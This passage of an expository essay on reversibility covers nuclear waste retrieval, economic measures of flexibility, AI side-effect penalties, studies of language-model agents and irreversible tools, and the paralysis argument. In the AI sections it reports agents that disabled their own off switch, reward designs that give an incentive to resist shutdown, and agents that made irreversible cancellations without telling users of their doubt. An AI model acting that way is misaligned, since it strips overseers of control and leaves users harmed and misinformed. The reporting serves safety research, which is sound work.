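| 2 | In an open underground cell | Running the placement operation backwards | Also the rock and the engineered cell; staff still manage and monitor the site |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Preparatory work underground | Also the cell's backfill or seal; staff still maintain the access galleries |
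| 4 | In a sealed zone of the repository | Digging out the galleries again | Also the filled galleries; the zone needs no upkeep, but records and controls continue |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Digging new access from the surface, perhaps with new support facilities | Also the sealed shafts; monitoring continues for as long as possible |
| 6 | In the same place, in the distant future | Eventually, mining | The rock and remaining barriers, with much lower radioactivity; perhaps markers on the site |

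Each step from stage 2 to stage 5 adds a barrier that a later generation would have to dig through, and makes the waste's safety depend less on what people do. At stage 2 somebody has to run the site every day, but by stage 5 it should remain safe even if everyone forgets it is there.

The agency's shorter account of the project, *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012), concludes that retrievability is "a matter of degree" and that geological disposal is in principle always reversible. The second claim is true only because it sets no limit on cost. With unlimited money and time, people could retrieve almost anything that stays in one place, so residents near a repository learn very little from the word "retrievable" alone. The agency says experience suggests that retrieving waste would cost about as much as disposing of it did, or more. Retrieval would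 also expose workers to radiation, require a new licence if done after closure, and require someone to build facilities to receive the waste.

There is some practical evidence that waste can be retrieved in the early stages. Operators of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, have twice retrieved a package because of doubts about quality control, once at a regulator's request and once on their own initiative. Engineers have also tested retrieval in an underground laboratory in Sweden and from a simulated cell in France. The case for retrieval in the later stages rests more on argument. The national programmes that call for retrievability do not require anyone to demonstrate it, only to show that it would be possible in principle.

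Of the five specifications, the R-scale is clear about the variable, which is the location of the waste. It is fairly clear about closeness, since whole packages can be retrieved in the earlier stages but may have decayed by stage 6. It gives no dates, because each country decides how long its stages last. It only ranks the stages by cost, so a reader learns that stage 4 is harder than stage 3 but not by how much. The agency assumes the effort will come from a future society that is able and willing to do the work. That is a large assumption about people several centuries away, although it is hard to see what else the agency could assume.

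In the waste literature, the principle of preserving options for later generations conflicts with the principle of not burdening them. An open repository keeps the waste within reach, but it also brings running costs, radiation exposure for staff, a continuing risk of accidents, and a need for lasting, functioning institutions. For this reason the agency insists that a repository must qualify as safe without relying on retrieval, and that the ability to retrieve waste does not justify burying it before the safety case is convincing.

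The everyday advice to prefer what can be undone would favour stage 1 and keep the waste in a surface store indefinitely. But if the guards leave and the containers leak into a river, nobody can collect what has washed downstream. Sealing the galleries makes the packages harder to recover but makes such a leak less likely. The cautious choice therefore depends on whether it matters more to be able to reverse the burial or to reduce the risk of contamination that no one could reverse.

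## Measuring the options an act leaves open

The R-scale tracks one variable, the location of the waste. Most acts open some possibilities and close others, so following the advice to keep one's options open requires a way to compare whole sets of options. Economists had proposed several such methods by 1990. Designers of artificial agents later wrote formulas for the same purpose, which had to be more exact because a machine would follow them literally.

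### Ranking sets of options

In "Flexibility and Uncertainty" (1984), Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy treat flexibility as a property of the position someone takes now. One position is more flexible than another if it leaves a larger set of later positions available at every level of cost. Suppose a baker can lease a shop or buy one. For $10,000 she could move from the leased shop to any of six other sites, but from the bought one to only two of those six. The lease is more flexible if it also leaves her the larger set of sites at every other budget.

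"Larger" here means that one set contains the other, so there is no need to count the sites, and a seventh site next door to the sixth would not distort the comparison. But the definition often gives no answer, including in most hard choices, because each option leaves open something that the other closes. If owning the shop would let the baker build a flat above it, which a tenant may not do, then neither owning nor renting counts as more flexible.

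David Kreps took a different approach in 1979. He considered someone who ranks menus today and will choose a dish from one of them later. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. He also assumed that if adding certain dishes to a menu is worth nothing to her, adding them is still worth nothing once the menu has grown. Kreps proved that anyone whose consistent ranking meets both conditions behaves as if she were unsure what she will want, and values each menu *M* by

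*v*(*M*) = Σ*ₛ* max *U*(*z*, *s*), where the maximum is over the dishes *z* in *M*

Here *s* is one of the moods she may be in when she chooses, and *U*(*z*, *s*) is how much she would value dish *z* in that mood, with likelier moods counting for more. To score a menu, we take the value of its best dish in each mood and add these values up. Suppose steak is worth 10 to her in a hungry mood and 1 in a delicate one, while fish is worth 2 in a hungry mood and 8 in a delicate one. A menu with only steak scores 11, one with only fish scores 10, and one with both scores 10 + 8 = 18. Adding an identical second steak leaves the score at 18.

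Kreps's method handles near-identical options well, but only because it starts from a person's preferences. It can represent her ranking but doesn't show whether the ranking is sensible or how to combine it with anyone else's. A planner who wants to leave options open for people in 2300 doesn't know what they will prefer. The first assumption, that a larger menu is never worse, also fails for people like Ulysses, who want a smaller menu because they expect to choose badly from a larger one.

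In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu tried to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, without using preferences. They proposed three conditions. All sets with only one option offer the same freedom, namely none. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them ranks higher. They proved that these conditions, though each sounds harmless, together allow only one ranking, which orders sets by how many options they contain.

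They saw the difficulty themselves and illustrated it with ways to travel. By the first condition, a traveller who can only take the train is as free as one who can only take a blue car. If both are also offered a red car, they are still equally free by the third condition. But the first now has a train and a car, while the second has two cars that differ only in colour. If both lose their driving licences, only the first can still travel. Counting options gives the blue car and the train equal value as additions because it ignores how similar the options are.

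### Unreachability and relative reachability

An artificial agent needs such a measure when its designers cannot list everything it should leave alone. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. If the reward is for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands in the way, the agent learns to walk through the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, written at the AI company DeepMind, describe a general remedy. At each step the agent receives

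*r* − *βd*

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the state of the world has moved from a baseline, and *β* sets how heavily that counts. For now the baseline can be the state before the act.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A ban on everything irreversible would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. If the designers choose *β* well, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

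The remaining task is to define *d*. Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability, or how easily the agent can still bring about a state *y* from its present state *x*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over *π* of E[*γ*^*N*]

A policy *π* is a rule for what the agent does in every state, and *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y* under that policy. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant states count for less. E is the average over chance events along the way, and "max" means that we take the policy with the highest average. If the agent is certain to get to *y* in three steps and *γ* is 0.99, the reachability of *y* is 0.99³, or about 0.97. If it can never get there, the reachability is 0. When *γ* equals 1, distance doesn't matter, and *R* is called undiscounted reachability, which is the agent's best chance of ever getting to *y*.

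The simplest penalty is the unreachability of the baseline. If *b* is the baseline state and *s* is the state after the act, then

*d* = 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*)

Without discounting, this penalty formalizes the everyday question "can we get back?" Its weakness is that any act that rules out a return scores 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Once the agent has broken one vase, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the others.

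Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ*ᵧ* max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

*S* is the set of all possible states and |*S*| is the number of states in it. For each state *y*, we calculate how much harder it is to reach after the act than from the baseline, recording zero if it is easier. The penalty is the average of these values over all states. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty grows with the damage.

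They compared the two measures in a small simulated grid where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can take a short route that pushes the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer one that pushes it to the side. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state. After the longer route, it can push the box back, but it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Unreachability therefore gives both routes the maximum penalty, so the agent took the short one. Under relative reachability, the agent took the longer route, because a box in a corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else.

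Because gains count as zero, an agent cannot make up for closing one possibility by opening another. It can do so under a simple count of reachable states, or under empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent destroys a dish of food and puts a vase in its place, its empowerment may not change at all.

### A meadow with five states

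In a world without chance, undiscounted relative reachability is the share of all states that people could reach from the baseline and cannot reach after the act. It is therefore a count, like Pattanaik and Xu's ranking. For example, a meadow might have five possible states, all of which its owner can reach from the meadow as it is. Act A is to dig a gravel quarry. Act B is to plough the meadow and sign a farming trust's covenant, which forbids digging for gravel but allows houses.

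| State | Reachable before the act | After A (quarry) | After B (farm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0: old meadow (the baseline) | Yes | No | No |
| s1: farmland | Yes | No | Yes |
| s2: quarry | Yes | Yes | No |
| s3: lake in the flooded quarry | Yes | Yes | No |
| s4: houses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither act lets the owner return to the old meadow, so unreachability is 1 for both. Under relative reachability, Act A scores 2/5, or 0.4, because it puts two of the five states out of reach, and Act B scores 3/5, or 0.6, because it puts three out of reach. An owner who wanted to keep options open would therefore choose Act A, digging the quarry.

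Now a farmer correctly objects that "farmland" is four different states, since the land could grow wheat, barley, beans or potatoes, and anyone who farms it can switch between them. The list now has eight states. Act A closes off the meadow and all four crops, so it scores 5/8. Act B closes off the meadow, the quarry and the lake, so it scores 3/8. The measure now favours the farm, although the land, the acts and their consequences have not changed.

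An angler could reverse the ranking again by counting a lake with trout, carp, pike or perch as four different states. If we describe farmland as *m* states and the quarry and lake together as *q* states, act A closes off *m* + 1 states and act B closes off *q* + 1. The quarry ranks higher when *m* is smaller than *q*, and the farm ranks higher when *m* is larger, so whoever draws up the list of states can decide the result. The crops play the same part here as the red and blue cars in Pattanaik and Xu's example.

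One repair that Krakovna and colleagues suggest is to give each state its own weight, perhaps learned from people's judgements. If the meadow, the quarry, the lake and the houses each have a weight of 1/5 and each crop has a weight of 1/20, the scores return to 0.4 and 0.6. This works only because somebody has decided that the four crops together matter as much as the lake. The farmer might disagree, and the formula provides no way to decide who is right.

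Describing the world as finely as possible does not solve the problem either. If a state records which people exist, relative reachability has to compare the bus driver's two choices by counting the futures that each closes off, which does not help him. If the list of states is very coarse, hardly any act scores above zero. A useful list is somewhere in between, and choosing one requires a view about which differences matter. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a review of such penalties, notes that in 2017 Armstrong and Levinstein had already stressed the need for a meaningful description of states.

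The exact calculation is also hard to carry out because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. A world with a thousand states requires about a million values. Krakovna and colleagues say the calculation is not feasible for anything more complex than the simple grids in their experiments.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the question of which states an agent can still reach with the question of how well it could still pursue other goals. Their method is attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent its task and a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue but uses to measure its own impact. When it takes action *a* in state *s*, the penalty is

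Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ*ᵢ* |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then did its best at that goal, with later rewards discounted. The vertical bars make every difference positive. The agent's reward for the step becomes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

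*R* is the reward for the task, and *λ* sets how cautious the agent should be. Scale is usually the sum of all the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅), so the size of the penalty does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose a digging robot in the meadow has three auxiliary goals: growing food, selling gravel and keeping orchids. If it does nothing, it could still score 10, 8 and 10 on them. If it digs the quarry, it could score 0, 9 and 0. The penalty is 10 + 1 + 10 = 21, the scale is 10 + 8 + 10 = 28, and the ratio is 0.75. With *λ* at 0.67, the default value Turner and colleagues used, the robot loses about 0.5 for digging. If the task is worth 1, it will still dig unless it finds a way to do the job with a smaller penalty.

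The sum over goals resembles Kreps's sum over moods, with each goal standing for something the designers may turn out to want. But the robot is also penalized for becoming *better* at selling gravel, whereas Kreps's diner would have no reason to penalize a gain. Turner and colleagues penalized gains because of the off switch. An agent about to be shut down can improve its prospects on nearly every goal by disabling the switch, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalizing gains also makes the agent more reluctant to make changes that people would welcome.

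Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which each state has its own auxiliary goal and only losses count. An agent with one goal per state would therefore still switch between the quarry and the farm when someone listed the crops. With fewer goals, the result depends on which goals the designers pick.

Turner and colleagues found that picking the goals at random worked surprisingly well. In one small grid, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner, even though none of the goals was about crates. Their explanation is that many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint gets in the way of most things people want to do on a factory floor, so an agent that protects a few arbitrary goals tends to protect other goals too.

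The method also penalizes easily reversible acts only lightly, for a reason that *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) makes exact. If an agent can get from one state to another and back in at most *k* steps each way, then for any goal with a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the values of the two states differ by at most (1 − *γ*^*k*)/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* at 0.97 and *k* at 3, that is about 2.9, while the highest possible value is 33.3. So the agent gets only a small penalty for moving a crate it could put back in three steps, whichever goals the designers chose.

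The same paper tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of coloured cells grow and die by fixed rules. SafeLife has billions of possible states, while the earlier grids had dozens. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain cells but was not told to leave the green ones alone. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent. They used a single auxiliary goal, from a small neural network that had learned to compress images of the game into one number.

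| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent that had no penalty | Reward, compared with the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The method reduced side effects in all four tasks, but by very different amounts. In the three tasks where nothing moved by itself, a crude penalty for every changed cell reduced them at least as much, though the agent usually earned less reward. In the task with random yellow cells, the crude penalty left the agent wandering about and usually earning nothing. The way of describing the world mattered here too, since the benefit mostly disappeared in the first task in the table when the researchers replaced the learned compression with a random one.

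When *λ* was high enough, the agent stopped moving altogether. A motionless agent disturbs no green cells, so it gets a perfect score for side effects. Similarly, in the earlier small-grid results, the penalty for finishing the task always exceeded the reward when *λ* was above 1, because finishing ended the agent's chance to pursue any auxiliary goal.

These experiments are now of historical interest, since they used small networks trained to play one game. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, and adjust *λ* while the agent works.

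### Language-model agents and the undo button

Agents built on large language models act by calling tools, which are functions such as "cancel a reservation" or "delete a folder". Nobody can list all the states of an airline's records and everything that depends on them. Several papers from 2026 therefore assess whether anyone could undo a single action, instead of assessing whole sets of options. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's changes to the world, which its operator may not be able to undo, from what the agent has learned, which the operator can always erase by cutting back the text it works from.

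In classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, an action is reversible if some further sequence of actions restores the state before it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds a gate on this definition. A person writes down in advance which tool undoes which, and how completely. Before the agent changes anything, the program looks for a sequence of undo steps and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A step that only compensates for the action scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *w* is the person's confidence in the entry and *l* is the share lost, for example to a cancellation fee. With full confidence and a loss of 0.25, the score is 0.75. The gate blocks anything below 0.80.

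A sequence of steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. One step that nobody can undo brings the score to zero, and so do ten such steps, so the gate, like unreachability, doesn't account for scale. This may not matter much for a gate that only allows or blocks actions. The effect of caution on task performance matters more. Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The gate raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings but made the two strongest worse, and it lowered five of the six scores in the shop. Task scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

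*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes, from those that only read information to those that send messages to outsiders, which can't be taken back. A tool counts as exactly reversible only if the old state is on record, the user has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. His ratings matched the draft classes for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for 6. Because he is a co-author and had help, this is weak evidence about whether the classes are correct. The reasons for the differences are familiar, though, and include who would do the restoring and whether anyone else might have seen the change.

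Their tests also contain a real case of the meadow problem. An agent creates a table in a database and then deletes it, but the database keeps an empty internal table that it used for numbering rows. Whether the deletion restored the old state depends on whether that leftover is part of the state. Waghmare and Sufi had to choose what to compare, and they compared the database's structure and rows but not the layout of its file on disk. They also found that deleting a table can wipe out a row that a colleague has added to it since, even though the database then looks as it did before the agent started.

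A label on a tool helps only if the agent stops to think before using it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is fine to carry out and the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent stop or ask. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in fewer than half. An agent that always acts or always refuses would score zero. Some agents noticed the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one, they cancelled first, then found no suitable seat, and left the traveller without a flight.

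Agents also cause side effects when they succeed at their tasks, like a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in simulated office work, 11 models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs in which they achieved the goal.

Newer models are more careful, at least when their tools show them a reason to be. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", using a tool that could not reverse the action. The search showed one matching record but reported that two existed. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 went ahead in more than half of their runs. Three of the latest models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, never did, because they opened the other record first. When the search returned one record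 and gave no hint of a second, the same three models acted in at least 93 per cent of runs.

Zhao and colleagues then told 13 of the earlier agents that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back acted more often, as the everyday rule recommends. But 12 agents went ahead after a search reported two matches, and 11 of them mentioned the doubt to the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. If an agent makes a wrong cancellation and says nothing, the user may not find out until it is too late to reverse it.

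## What counts as doing nothing

Saying that an act closed off an option means comparing the world after the act with another world in which the option was still open. The residual effect and relative reachability both need such a world as their baseline. The choice of baseline hardly matters in the meadow, because nothing happens there unless the owner acts. In other settings, other people and the weather change things too, so a measure of reversibility has to separate their changes from the agent's.

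Suppose a gardener takes over a garden on 1 March. She digs a drain in April, a storm blows down a pear tree in May, and on 1 June she paints the shed. We could compare the garden that evening with any of three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the garden on 1 March, with the tree standing and no drain.
- **Inaction:** the garden as it would be on 1 June if she had never touched it, with the tree down and no drain.
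- **Stepwise inaction:** the garden as it would be if she had left out only her latest act, with the tree down, the drain in place and the shed unpainted.

With the starting-state baseline, the storm damage counts as her doing. With the inaction baseline, it does not, but the drain counts as a change for as long as it exists. With the stepwise baseline, the drain counts as a change only on the day she digs it, and after that it is treated as part of the existing garden.

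### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines in small grids with a conveyor belt that moves one square after each of the agent's actions. In one grid, the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way. The designers want it to leave the dish alone. A performance score of 1 means the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it did not.

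An agent with no penalty for side effects scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0, because they took the diner's food. Once the diner eats the sushi, every state that contains it becomes unreachable, and the agent is penalized for that loss. Stopping the meal reduces the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference. With the other two baselines, the agents scored close to 1, because the diner eats the sushi in the baseline as well.

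In the other grid, a vase will fall off the end of the belt and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The danger is offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work to get back to the baseline. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points, and put the vase back on to break. The vase is broken in the baseline because the agent never acts there. As long as the vase is whole, the states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than they are in the baseline, so the agent receives a small penalty at every step until the vase breaks.

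| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the diner's food (interference) | Leaves the vase safe |
| Inaction | Leaves the food alone | Puts the vase back to break (offsetting) |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the food alone | Leaves the vase safe |

The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability. The researchers tried eight values of *β*, the weight of the penalty, and reported the best, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the failures. Undiscounted relative reachability, by contrast, caused no offsetting even with the inaction baseline, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so the agent received no penalty for it. But in another test, with the same penalty and baseline, the agent disabled its own off switch.

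### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline avoids both faults, but it misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it lands, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the latest step, so the agent gets no penalty. The usual remedy is a rollout, which simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. Comparing a rollout from the falling vase with one from the vase still in the agent's hand shows the damage before it happens.

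Even with rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent is penalized, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, the baseline includes the open door and the coming breakage, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline instead uses a world where the agent stayed at home and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

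Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes part of what it did. The stepwise baseline therefore removes the useful kind of offsetting along with the harmful kind, while the inaction baseline allows both.

For this reason the 2020 paper returns to the inaction baseline, with a new way of measuring side effects. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to carry out tasks that someone might set it later, where each possible state of the world is one such task. Without a baseline, this makes the agent take the sushi, because some later task might need it. The researchers therefore added an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far. If the real agent could complete a later task in *n* steps and the idle one in *n*′ steps, the real agent's reward for that task, in a world without chance, is

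*γ*^max(*n*, *n*′)

With *γ* at 0.99, a task that takes the idle agent three steps and the real agent five is worth 0.99⁵, about 0.95. If the real agent could do it in one step, it would get 0.99³, about 0.97, the same as for matching the idle agent. A task that needs the eaten sushi is worth nothing because the idle agent can never complete it, so the real agent has no reason to save the dish.

The paper also defines interference exactly. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the reward for the current task removed, some course of action earns more of the extra reward than the default course does. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method creates no such incentive in a world without randomness. In the sushi grid, the agent took the dish in every episode without the idle agent as a filter, and never with it. When a small neural network estimated the rewards, the agent took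 the dish an average of 0.64 times per episode without the filter and 0.05 times with it.

Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and it should not break the vase on the others, so it would have to know whether the person would knock it over this time. A simulator can run the same world again with the same random numbers, but the researchers did not see how to do this outside a simulation.

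The inaction baseline also brings back the problem of the agent that returns the vase to the belt. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish this case from that of the open door by purpose. Saving the vase was the point of the task, whereas opening the door was only a way of getting to the shop. They suggest rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is whole, so that it would lose more reward by breaking the vase than it would avoid in penalties.

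In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that earns reward for as long as the vase stays whole has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. They considered offsetting an unsolved problem in 2021, and solving it seems to take more than finding the right formula, because someone has to say which consequences the task was meant to bring about before good offsetting can be told from bad.

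### When doing nothing is the dangerous option

An agent driving a car along a winding road will crash whenever it stops acting. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline therefore penalizes almost nothing the agent does. For example, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

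"Keep following the road" would be a better default, but someone who understands driving has to supply it, and it would be no use to a cleaning robot. Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent safe behaviour. In the future-tasks paper, it represents only what happens by default, which may be bad, and is used to filter out events that the agent did not cause. One baseline may not be able to serve both purposes, since the crash in the car example is what would have happened by default but is a terrible standard for driving.

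Another problem is that if small acts change the weather, almost anything the agent does will produce a world very different from the one in which it did nothing. A heavy penalty then keeps the agent from acting, while a light one may fail to distinguish a different pattern of clouds from a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues note that the problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction. A bus-driving machine that could foresee Anna and Ben would face an enormous penalty for holding the doors.

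Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities instead of particular histories, much as Shiller does with his probability shift. This would remove most of the penalty for holding the doors. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of the proposal.

### The paralysis argument

People who try not to do harm face a similar problem. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, address non-consequentialists, who typically hold that it is worse to do harm than to allow it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

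1. Almost any act changes who will exist, and whatever those people do is partly a result of it. Over the centuries, one drive to the supermarket will cause many deaths and prevent many others.
2. We have no more reason to expect such deaths, or such rescues, if we drive than if we stay at home.
3. If we drive, we do the harms that follow indirectly. If we sit still, we only allow whatever harms occur.
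4. The reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit.
5. The reason to provide a benefit is no stronger than the reason to let someone else provide it.
6. The indirect effects matter far more than the ones we can foresee.

It follows that we should do as little as possible.

Step 4 explains why most people think it wrong to drive over one person on a narrow path to reach five who are drowning. For step 5, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine that you have a single vial of medicine, which you could use to save one person or let somebody else use to save five. Clearly you should let the other person use it, even though you would not be the one saving the five.

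Some invented weights show how the steps combine. Count a death you cause as −2, a death you allow as −1, and a life saved as +1, whoever saves it. Suppose 100 deaths and 100 rescues will happen whether or not you drive. Driving scores 100 − 200 = −100, and staying at home scores 100 − 100 = 0. To make up the difference, the milk would have to be worth as much as saving 100 lives.

MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion that one should sit still and starve as absurd, and they use it to challenge the premises. They favour escaping it by devoting one's life to improving the very long-term future, so that the expected long-run benefits justify acting. This is extremely demanding, and non-consequentialists have often criticized rival theories for demanding too much.

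### Replies to the paralysis argument

Lenman holds that an agent should ordinarily disregard consequences that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this requires a cut-off, and that no single probability will work as one. If we may ignore a risk of killing one person because it falls below a set probability, we may also ignore the same risk of killing a million.

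One can also argue that nobody has grounds for complaint, because the drive is no more likely to harm any given person than to help them. They reply with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian when this saves a larger number of patients on board. Buying it might improve everyone's chances of survival, but it still seems wrong.

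Richard Yetter Chappell's blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) relays David O'Brien's suggestion to forbid only harms that people intend or use as a means. The shopper intends no deaths, so she may go. But the restriction also removes the objection to driving over the person on the path, because the rescuer neither intends that death nor uses it as a means. Many non-consequentialists want to keep that objection.

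*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares driving to the shops with having a child, which also sets off an endless series of unknown harms and benefits. Most non-consequentialists think having children is permissible, so presumably they do not weigh harms so heavily that benefits can never make up for them. This reply challenges a premise stated in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument, that we cannot assume our everyday actions do much more good than harm. The post also claims that devoting ourselves to the long-term future does not avoid the problem, because an act that makes a long human future more likely brings about all the harms in that future, and these far outnumber the harms that follow from a drive to the shops.

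A commenter on the post questions the notion of causation that step 3 depends on. Carbon emissions caused a flood in the sense that they made such floods more likely. A schoolteacher who once kept someone's mother late did not cause that person's birth in this sense, even though the person would not otherwise have been born. If doing harm means making harm more likely, the shopper does none. This seems to me the most promising reply, but another of MacAskill and Mogensen's cases is a problem for it. An arms trader can sell weapons to a brutal dictator who would otherwise buy them from a competitor. The sale makes the killings no more likely, yet the trader should refuse. A defender of the reply could say that the trader, unlike the shopper, knowingly takes part in a particular crime, but this concedes that probability isn't all that matters.

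The remaining objection is that sitting still may not count as doing nothing. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. If you lie there, you kill her. On Bennett's analysis, you make something happen if it depends on your behaving in one of a narrow range of ways, and very few of the ways you could behave involve keeping perfectly still. So a future that depends on your keeping still is as much your doing as one that depends on your driving.

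MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole future may depend on your sitting still even though no single event in it does. That is hard to reconcile with step 1. If someone born in 2300 would not exist had the traffic been slightly different, her existence probably depends on your stillness just as narrowly as other people's would have depended on your drive. Their better answer is a case in which a man daydreams in a sealed room while dust settles on an electric circuit and sets off a bomb that kills someone. Most people would say that he let the victim die, but Bennett's analysis implies that he killed the victim. MacAskill and Mogensen are not fully confident that their argument favours immobility. If it does not, they suspect it favours something almost as bleak, such as giving in to every impulse and never making a plan.

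### A person, a company and a government

Inaction is still a reasonable standard for judging a bystander's blame. We can easily picture the world as it would have been if he had taken another street, and most people would blame him more for pushing a stranger into a river than for failing to pull her out. The standard stops working once he has a part in the danger, for example if he is lying on a stranger's chest or steering a moving car.

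A company usually has a past, so the baselines give different answers about what it should do. Suppose a factory leaked solvent into a river for ten years and has now mended the pipe. If the company stopped acting today, the river would stay dirty, so measured against that baseline, cleaning it up looks optional. The inaction baseline is a world in which the company never opened, so the dirty river counts as damage it still has to put right, like the open door. This makes the inaction baseline better for harm the company has already done. It is much less useful if the company also supplies the town's drinking water. Without the company, another firm would probably have built the waterworks. But if the company shut them tomorrow, 40,000 people would have no drinking water, so for them the safe default is that it keeps the pumps running.

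A neutral default is hardest to justify for governments. Nobody can say what a country would be like if its government had never acted, since there would be no courts, no land registry and perhaps no country. If a government stopped acting today, the country would not stay as it is. When ministers speak of doing nothing, they normally mean leaving the present law in force, and it is a separate question whether that law deserves any preference because it is already in force. Keeping it in force also takes constant work. If the law lets the factory discharge waste into the river, a government that "does nothing" will go on renewing the permit, and its police will remove anyone who blocks the pipe.

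## When it pays to delay an irreversible act

A government may leave a valley alone in the hope of learning more before it decides what to do. Waiting means that the benefits of acting come later or not at all. But if the act is hard to undo, waiting also has a benefit that ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, the economists behind the redwood example, made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The French economist Claude Henry published a similar one in the same year.

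The ordinary analysis uses today's estimates to compare developing a place now with never developing it. It leaves out a third option, which is to wait, learn more and then choose. An irreversible decision rules out that option. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, Arrow and Fisher conclude that the expected benefits of such a decision should be "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

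### The valley

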